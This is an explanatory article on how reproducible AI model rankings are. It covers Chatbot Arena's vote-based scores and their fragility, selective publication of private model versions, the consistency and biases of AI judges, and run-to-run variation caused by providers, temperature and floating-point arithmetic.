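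On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or calls a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Normally nobody else rates that pair of answers, so the number of ratings per item (K) is 1, while the number of items (N) runs into the millions. The voters are self-selected and their prompts serve as the test items, but the site knows little about the voters or the prompts.

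### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each competitor one number for its strength. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the usual Elo scale, it is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

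A 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

The statistical model can also rank chatbots that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of contests, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. This works only if a single number can describe a chatbot's strength. If A is better at poetry and C at programming, the result depends on how many visitors ask for each.

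In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. A seven-point lead gives Carbon an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)), or 51.0%, counting a tie as half a win. A version of the leaderboard that excludes ties has about a quarter fewer votes for each of the top models. If a quarter of the contests between Carbon and Argon were also ties, Carbon would win about 385 of every 1,000, lose 365 and tie 250. The tenth-placed model, 26 points behind Carbon, would have an expected score of 46% against it.

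If we ignore ties, a study would need about 19,000 direct contests to have an 80% chance of finding a preference as small as 51–49 significant. In an undated copy of the leaderboard with almost the same leading scores, Arena gives the first model 1,526 ± 10 points, from 4,273 votes against all its opponents, and the second 1,522 ± 5. It also lists first to third as the plausible range of ranks for both models, which the order of the names alone doesn't show.

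### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 votes released by Chatbot Arena for small sets whose removal would change the top-ranked model. There were too many possible sets to test them all, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Deleting two votes, or 0.003%, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

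Both votes were upsets in which a GPT-4 version lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects. Upsets have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry calculation adjusts scores according to how far a result differs from the prediction. If a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, that vote pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win would have pulled it up.

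Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other leaderboards and on two sports.

| Dataset | Votes or games deleted to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
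| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Men's tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, and its 58 human raters were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the expert raters and curated questions probably explain why its ranking was much harder to change. The questions may matter more than the raters, since the AI-judged version was also fairly robust.

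Part of the difference comes from the number of models compared. MT-bench compares only six, so each takes part in a third of the contests on average. The Arena data covers 64 models, and each appears in about 3%. Deleting a tenth of one model's contests would therefore remove about 3% of MT-bench's votes but only 0.3% of Arena's. The size of the leader's margin also matters. After the team removed every contest involving Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two.

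Careless raters can't explain the basketball result, because game scores don't depend on raters' opinions. The dataset covers the 50 teams with the most games in the league's history, and the best of them were close in strength. Similar strength among the top competitors is therefore enough to make a Bradley–Terry ranking fragile, however good the votes are.

### What the check says about a rerun

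A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary between random samples of votes. Huang and colleagues instead chose the votes whose deletion would be most damaging. Random sampling would hardly ever leave out that particular set, so their result doesn't predict what a fresh sample would show. When they deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In each of the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial. On WebDev Arena, for example, deleting 18 chosen votes changed the leader, but deleting about 105 at random never did.

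The random trials are more informative about a rerun. If deleting 1% of votes changes the Arena leader 23% of the time, the original lead must have been less than a tenth of its standard error. In a fresh sample of the same size, the order of those two GPT-4 versions would be close to a coin toss. The perfect results elsewhere don't show that a new sample would produce the same leader, because every trial kept 99% of the original votes. A lead of a third of a standard error would usually hold in all 100 trials, but a new sample would reverse it about 40% of the time.

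Deleting chosen votes is more useful than a confidence interval for checking whether a conclusion depends on a few ratings that might be mistakes. The interval can miss this, particularly if the same visitors vote many times and their votes aren't independent.

### Careless and arbitrary votes

Arena's visitors come to use the chatbots and have little reason to vote carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used the same public release of votes to test how much careless voting could change the rankings. They treated the existing votes as correct, replaced some with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

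Random votes don't favour any model on average. If 60% of careful visitors prefer A to B, replacing a tenth of the votes with coin tosses lowers A's expected share to 59%. A still leads, though the result is noisier. The five-place moves probably reflect how close the models' scores are in that part of the table. Nobody knows what share of real votes are careless, so the 10% is an assumption. Deliberate manipulation does more harm because the votes all favour the same model. In the same test, manipulating 10% of votes raised every target model by at least four places.

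Careful raters may also disagree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates with an interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five criteria including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. It was low even when they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, two models of clearly different ability.

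The site therefore can't identify careless voters from disagreement alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each visitor ranks the models over many votes, since people often agree more on overall rankings than on single answers, as the English–Chinese translation raters did. They also argue that arbitrary votes on open questions carry some information. If visitors can't choose between two good answers, the models are close on that kind of question, and the scores should reflect it. This becomes a problem when such questions crowd out the ones on which models differ.

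### Publishing the best of several scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and could choose which to publish. For January to March 2025, they counted 10 such versions from Google, none from academic laboratories and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

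Choosing the best score creates a bias even if every version is identical. Each measured score is the model's true score plus an error that depends on which visitors happened to vote. The highest of several scores is likely to be one with a large positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve, then:

expected best score = true score + c × standard error

Here c depends only on how many versions the company tests. The last column is for a standard error of 10 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±20 points.

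| Identical versions tested | c | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

If the company enters the winner again and new visitors vote, the new error is independent of the old one and averages zero, so the score tends to fall towards its true value even though the model has not changed. The same thing happens when researchers try several designs and publish the one with the most impressive result.

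In practice the versions differ, so some of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to the standard error. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would remain in a rerun.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies overstates the bias, because publishing the better score gains only half that gap over the average of the two. Each score has a confidence interval of roughly ±20, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but publishing only the best score turns that noise into a higher rating.

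The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are harder to rely on. The main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

When a developer chooses among versions, the score may also describe a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, the site said that Meta had customised the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard to appeal to human raters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then added the version that Meta had released for download. Anyone who repeated the test with that version would have been testing a different system.

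### The site's reply

Arena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the main findings.

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes |
| Identical models got different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is expected noise |
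| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any developer can test as many versions as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine models before release since January 2025 |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | The site published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 |
| Open models account for only 8.8% of the data | The share is 40.9% if it includes models with downloadable weights |
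| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, instead of Arena's voters |

Arena is right about the simulation, and its estimate fits the formula. A model with a few thousand votes has a standard error of about 5 points, and 2.25 times 5 is about 11. Cohere's scores had standard errors of about 10, which would give 20 points for 27 identical versions. Chance alone therefore probably adds 10 to 20 points, which is far less than 100 but more than the seven points between first and second place in November 2026.

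The bias shrinks as new votes arrive. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will be about 5.5 points too high after 6,000 and about 1 point too high after 30,000. But companies announce a new model's score on release, when the bias is largest.

Arena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. A version that visitors really prefer would keep its lead in a rerun on the site. Singh and colleagues worry that such versions suit Arena's visitors without being better for other people. That is a question of validity, which can't be resolved by collecting more votes from the same visitors.

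Arena's reply on access is less convincing. It promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Letting every developer do this also helps large companies most if smaller ones don't know they can. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues' paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to other models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena's objection to the 112% figure is fair, because a gain with an AI judge on fixed prompts may not carry over to public votes.

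### What has changed since

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 17 September 2025 the site began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. A day later it added a "preliminary" label for models that companies had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. This directly addresses selection bias if people who quote the score also mention the label.

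Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem with firmer rules about which version of a model is tested. If a company wants a score before the public can use its model elsewhere, it must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Arena also publishes its ranking software and a list of retired models.

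Selective publication is still possible. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a limit such as three versions at a time. Under the 2026 policy, a company can test several versions "subject to our system's constraints", is the only one to receive the results, and can withdraw an unreleased model. A reader still can't tell whether a new model's score comes from one attempt or the best of 27. The policy doesn't define how many new votes are "enough". Arena had promised 2,000 in its earlier reply, but only for models chosen from more than ten versions.

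### Why outsiders cannot rerun the ranking

Researchers can download some of the votes and the software to check that Arena calculates its scores correctly. Repeating the vote collection is harder, because the test has no fixed items. Each visitor writes a new prompt, and next month's visitors will be different people with different questions. Models join the leaderboard almost every day and others leave, so a model's opponents also change.

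The site's methods also change. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary conversations with a single chatbot into contests, and in May it began counting those votes. The new contests have longer and harder prompts, with more programming. They also introduced two biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose chatbot the visitor had already been using, which Arena corrects for in its calculations. These are reasonable improvements, but they mean that scores from April and June come from slightly different tests. If a model drops ten points between the two, an outsider can't easily tell whether the cause is chance, new visitors, different prompts or the new calculation.

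Under the 2023 definitions, the live ranking is therefore not repeatable, even though Arena never stops collecting votes. Researchers could still rerun a fixed part of it by taking a few thousand conversations from the public data, showing the same pairs of answers to new visitors, and checking whether the same models win. This would test how much the ranking depends on the voters, but not how much it depends on their prompts.

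## Replacing human raters with AI judges

Outsiders can't rerun Chatbot Arena because its visitors and their prompts keep changing. An AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person, seems to avoid this problem. If a team publishes its outputs, its prompt and the name of the judge, anyone can rerun the evaluation. AI judges are also cheap. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), 23,652 automated reviews of conference papers cost about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. A GDPval review by a human professional costs about $86.

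An AI judge may repeat its own verdicts but disagree with other judges, and judges that agree with each other may still disagree with people. Researchers have tested each kind of agreement separately.

### Running the same judge again

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Subasic and colleagues ran their judges five times with identical prompts. With the temperature close to zero, agreement between runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.39.

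In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each under fixed settings. On MT-bench, where a judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, the steadiest judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of examples. Its self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.563, compared with 0.265 for the least steady judge. Both were steadier on the simpler task of judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, with alphas of 0.788 and 0.326.

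Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that switching off the randomness made judges less accurate on the summary task. The loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the typical variation between runs, so this is weak evidence that switching it off does harm. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Users can't set the temperature of some current models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges each decide about 500 contests three times. The two judges whose temperature they could set to zero gave the same verdict all three times in 100% and 94% of contests. The other three, whose temperature they couldn't set, did so in 81% to 87%.

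AI judges repeat their scores less reliably on long documents. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers, a figure the article's headline mislabels as drift.

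Ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If every paper had a 94.4% chance of getting its usual score on each run, all ten scores would match for about 56% of papers. The scores also stayed within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were less consistent, repeating their scores exactly for just over 30% of papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the model.

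### New wording and new versions

An AI judge that gives consistent verdicts under one prompt may give different ones when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Subasic and colleagues tested published judge prompts alongside four paraphrases of each. In one paraphrase, the criterion "understandable" became "clear and easy to comprehend". Agreement across the wordings averaged 0.40 in the paper's detailed results, although its text gives 0.24. Both figures are far below the 0.89 for repeated runs of one prompt and the 0.80 for human raters who used the same paraphrases.

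The rewording changed some rankings but not others. The team ranked four models on several tasks, using 100 examples of each. On one set of everyday dialogues, the order was the same under all five wordings. On reading-comprehension questions with known answers, models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. This is surprising, because verdicts on single answers were more stable for questions with known answers than for open conversations. The four models may have been so close on reading comprehension that a few changed verdicts reordered them.

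Combining several wordings can help, but it is unclear how much. Subasic and colleagues got the highest correlation with human scores by using only verdicts that the judge gave under more than half of the wordings. That rule drops items without a majority verdict, which are probably the hardest. When the team kept those items and gave them their average score, the method beat plain averaging on only one of three datasets.

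Companies also replace their models within months. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave two versions of Claude Opus the same 183 randomly drawn ICLR submissions and the same instructions. Opus 4.6 rated 62% of the papers as worth accepting. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%, all of which Opus 4.6 had also accepted. When Guo reran each version on about two dozen of the papers, only one paper switched between accept and reject. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not eliminate the difference between them.

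The two versions' rankings of another 57 papers correlated at 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. A laboratory that repeats an evaluation with a newer version may therefore get a similar ranking but very different scores. It can repeat the evaluation exactly only if the company still offers the old version or the judge's weights can be downloaded.

### Two judges with the same mistake

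When a team has no human ratings, it often checks one AI judge against another from a different company. Han and Kim tested this practice on 4,000 Arena contests between nine models, using a visitor's vote for each contest. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and a model won only if the judge chose its answer both times.

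| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs of models in visitors' order | Significant winners that matched visitors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

The last column covers the 23 pairs of models for which visitors' votes produced a statistically significant winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each found a significant winner for all 23 and matched the visitors on 22. They were wrong about the same pair, so they agreed with each other on all 23, and checking one against the other added no information.

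If each judge had made one mistake at random, there would have been a 1 in 23 chance of both mistakes falling on the same pair. The overlap is some evidence of a shared preference, but a pair that is difficult for one judge is probably difficult for others too.

Checking against a second judge did help when one of the judges was poor. Luna found a significant winner for 14 pairs but agreed with the visitors on only seven, no better than chance. When Han and Kim required Luna and Haiku to agree, seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 comparisons had no conclusion. A team without human votes can't tell whether its two judges are good or share the same fault. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, so its results may not reflect how well it judges in normal use.

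The larger Claude models agreed with Arena's voters less often than the cheaper Haiku did. Their verdicts may depend more on correctness and less on presentation than the voters' do, but Han and Kim did not test this. The table measures agreement with the voters, who can be wrong.

Adding more AI judges does not ensure that they agree with human raters. Han and Kim cite an analysis in which Arena's team had twelve models judge 1,460 contests. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the visitor had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

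With only one visitor's vote per contest, we can't tell how often the twelve judges were wrong from their 39.4% disagreement with visitors. If 60.6% of all visitors would have preferred the judges' choice in every contest, the judges picked the more popular answer each time. But if 70% of visitors would have preferred the more popular answer in every contest, the judges must have picked it in only about 77% of contests.

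Han and Kim also found that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the visitor in 15.8% of the contests where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Here too, the judges may share a bias, or some visitors may have chosen an answer that most people would consider worse.

### Why rankings agree better than single votes

Haiku and Flash-Lite had kappas of about 0.3 with individual votes, yet they put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the visitors did. The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out contests that visitors had called ties, so every tie called by a judge counted as a disagreement. Judges called ties in 12% to 22% of contests.

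Averaging explains most of the rest. Disagreements over single contests largely cancel out across many contests, as they do between human raters, and this study included about 120 contests for each pair of models.

Averaging works only if the judge's disagreements with people don't favour one model. Luna's scores for Anthropic's models were 24.5 percentage points higher than the visitors' scores. With that gap, an Anthropic model that won 40% of visitors' votes would win about 64% of Luna's verdicts. Collecting more verdicts would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own companies, but Haiku did the opposite.

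Han and Kim's results on sample size fit this explanation. For 22 of 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to find the visitors' winner reliably. The visitors' votes were noisier, and eight pairs needed 50 or more votes. For 16 pairs, even the largest samples of Luna's verdicts tested, up to 100, were not enough.

### A close match on language questions

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for AI judges. LALA has 236 questions about language and literature, each with an ideal answer written by an expert. Six of those experts scored answers from 17 models on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the models' answers to reworded versions of 222 questions, using the same ideal answers and scoring rules.

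The human and AI rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Thirteen models had the same rank in both, none moved more than two places, and 132 of 136 pairs were in the same order. The two rankings were based on different answers, so the result also held with new wording and new model output.

However, the models differed enormously, which makes a ranking easier to reproduce. Human scores ranged from about 3% for two models without the usual training to follow instructions to 72% for Claude Fable 5. The correlation was still 0.982 without the two weakest models, but the experts ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro second, while Sol ranked itself second. This could be due to a bias towards its own answers or a difference between the two sets of answers.

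Agreement on single questions was much lower. Foster and colleagues found a correlation of 0.619 between each model's human score on a question and its average score from Sol. The two scores differed by at least one point, half the scale, in 20.7% of cases. Sol was a good substitute for human raters in ranking these models, but LALA provides less support for using it to judge individual answers. Testing that use directly would require people and Sol to score the same answers.

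The choice of judge also mattered. Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model than Sol, scored the same answers, and its ranking correlated with the experts' at only 0.819. Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B second, while Sol and the experts both ranked it eleventh. One question was about a joke in which "number" could mean a phone number or a colourful shirt. GPT-OSS explained the joke with an invented story about a vinyl record, and Qwen gave the answer full marks.

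### The alternative annotator test

Few tasks have people who agree perfectly, so it would be unfair to require an AI judge to match every human rating. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test, which compares the judge with individual human raters. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the AI judge or that person came closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
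3. Test whether the judge's share of wins and ties is higher than the person's share minus a chosen margin.
4. Repeat this for every person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin accounts for the lower cost of AI judges. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger margin when the judge would replace experts (such as 0.2) than when it would replace crowd workers (such as 0.1).

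Suppose that on 100 items the judge comes closer to the other raters 12 times, the person left out comes closer 18 times, and they tie 70 times. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 82% and the person's is 88%. The judge passes with a margin of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006) but fails with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.23), so a team should choose the margin before it sees the ratings.

The test is a better basis for replacing people than a high correlation alone, because it shows how well a person would have done at the same task. But its result depends on how reliable the human raters are. If three raters label items by tossing coins, an AI judge that does the same will match them as well as they match each other, and with enough items it will pass.

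The test also treats all disagreements alike. A judge that is right about most items but consistently scores one company's models too high could pass and still produce the wrong ranking. A pass applies only to the version, prompt and task that the team tested, so the team would have to run the test again after an update as large as the one between Guo's two versions of Opus.

### Settling a dispute between human panels

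In their 2025 overview, the ReproNLP organisers used language models as a sanity check on reruns. This is tempting when human raters disagree. In the case of August and colleagues' study of scientific definitions, two pairs of raters reached conflicting conclusions about which system made the fewest factual errors, and the language models' results supported the original pair.

The models' agreement with the original panel is useful evidence only if they would have disagreed with it if the panel had been wrong. Suppose the two panels seem equally believable at first. If the models would agree with the original panel 90% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement makes it 90% likely that the original panel is right. But if they share a bias with that panel and would agree with it 60% of the time even when it is wrong, and still 90% of the time when it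 is right, that likelihood is only 60%.

Such a bias is plausible here. For example, one system's definitions might sound more authoritative than another's, so both the models and the original raters might have checked them less carefully. Using several models might not help, since Han and Kim's two best judges made the same mistake.

The method is also somewhat circular, because researchers usually decide whether to trust an AI judge by comparing it with human raters. A judge that has matched one kind of rater will tend to agree with similar raters in a dispute. For factual errors, it would be better to have specialists examine the definitions on which the panels disagreed and cite a source for each error. Language models could help by flagging likely errors for the specialists to confirm or reject.

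### Consistent scores can be wrong

An AI judge's consistency is easy to measure without human ratings, but it does not show that the judge is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured both on the same 300 answers. Nine people and two small AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and each AI judge scored every answer three times.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
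|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967, far higher than in most studies of human ratings. Both judges are small, older models, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the low correlations provide little evidence about today's best judges.

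Newer AI judges can also give consistent ratings that differ from human judgments. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, an automated reviewer called Jev was among the most consistent, changing its rating of a paper on a second reading only 5% of the time. But it rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, although the conference had accepted 27.4% of its submissions. In Tiwari's study, a team that chose its judge by consistency alone would have picked Llama, whose scores were further from the human ones.

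## Variation from the model and the test set-up

AI judges sometimes change their verdicts between runs, but results can also vary on automatic tests that need no judge. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult four-option science questions and a fixed answer key. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, used it in a newsletter article to investigate why the same model gets different scores.

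The four popular testing programs that Epoch AI compared use the same questions but put different instructions around them. The default temperature is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and the temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites this range as evidence that scores depend on the settings, but omits that the differences were not statistically significant. Six points is only 12 questions, and Epoch AI saw variation of this size even when it kept the settings the same.

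Developers' own GPQA scores for leading models also did not differ significantly from Epoch AI's. Some gaps have been larger, as with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but could not identify how, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature.

The software matters more when a model works as an agent. A program called a scaffold then gives the model its instructions and tools, such as a way to edit files. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

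### The company that serves the model

Evaluators usually send their questions to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers, and many providers may offer the same open model. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond four times on several open models through different providers and found that scores differed between providers for every model. GLM-4.6, one of the newer models, scored about 80% through Together and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder.

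Much of that gap probably comes from failed requests instead of wrong answers. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived, and others returned empty or unfinished answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a provider returns nothing for half the questions, a model that gets 80% of the others right will score 40%. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before publishing results on its benchmark site.

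Other faults produce no error message. Amazon's service never received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The developer Willison points out that AI companies mostly leave outside providers to compress a model's weights and convert their format, and that the resulting mistakes can be hard to diagnose.

### Random choice of words

Models vary even when the provider makes no mistakes. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature, T, changes the odds:

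probability at temperature T = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Here p is a token's probability at a temperature of 1, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "yes" to 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, "yes" approaches 100%.

Evaluators can also fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only the draws. The probabilities can still change between runs.

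### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. In practice it often doesn't. In November, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described the problem as still unsolved in ordinary use.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which they add numbers. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, answers vary mainly because the number of people using a server keeps changing, and the batch size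 changes with it.

A summary on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports a test of this explanation. At temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. After Thinking Machines made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Everything the model wrote afterwards could then differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

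Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of processors and in batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each run would vary about as much. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Epoch AI describes the effect of dividing a model differently among processors as small, which fits the result on the larger test.

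Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed almost all the variation on AIME'24, but it takes more computing power. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit calculation for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they advise using a temperature above zero and reporting the average of several runs with error bars. Averaging several runs is more practical for people who use a company's servers, because they can't choose how the company does its arithmetic.

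### Updated and withdrawn models

Repeated runs in one afternoon can't show how a model will change over the following months. A company may update a model without changing its name, and users can't inspect the weights. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) lists this possibility as a limitation, because an unannounced update would look the same as ordinary randomness. A team can partly guard against this by running a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of its study. If answers differ more between the two dates than between runs on the same day, something has probably changed, though it could be the provider's software instead of the model.

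Model withdrawals are easier to notice. Sarkar measured eight open models through one commercial provider between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The provider withdrew four of them on 15 July. When Sarkar checked in August, ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available, so nobody could repeat the study as originally specified.

An approximate rerun may still be possible with an open model, because people can usually download its weights and run them elsewhere, though the differences between providers show that the answers might not be the same. This isn't possible with a closed model. Sarkar cites a 2024 article by Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich, who could no longer repeat their published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

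### How firm is a ranking?

Sarkar's study also tested whether its own ranking was stable. The models had to read a prompt and list its parts, such as rules and conditions. Each model did this two to five times per prompt, and Sarkar measured how far the lists matched:

overlap = parts in both lists / parts in either list

If one run lists A, B and C and the next lists B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The ranking therefore measures how consistent the runs are, not how accurate they are.

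Sarkar used the bootstrap to see how much the ranking depended on the choice of prompts. This method draws a new set of prompts from the original ones, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Sarkar then recalculated every model's average and ranked the models again, repeating the process 10,000 times and counting how often each model kept its place.

| Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Kept its rank |
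|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
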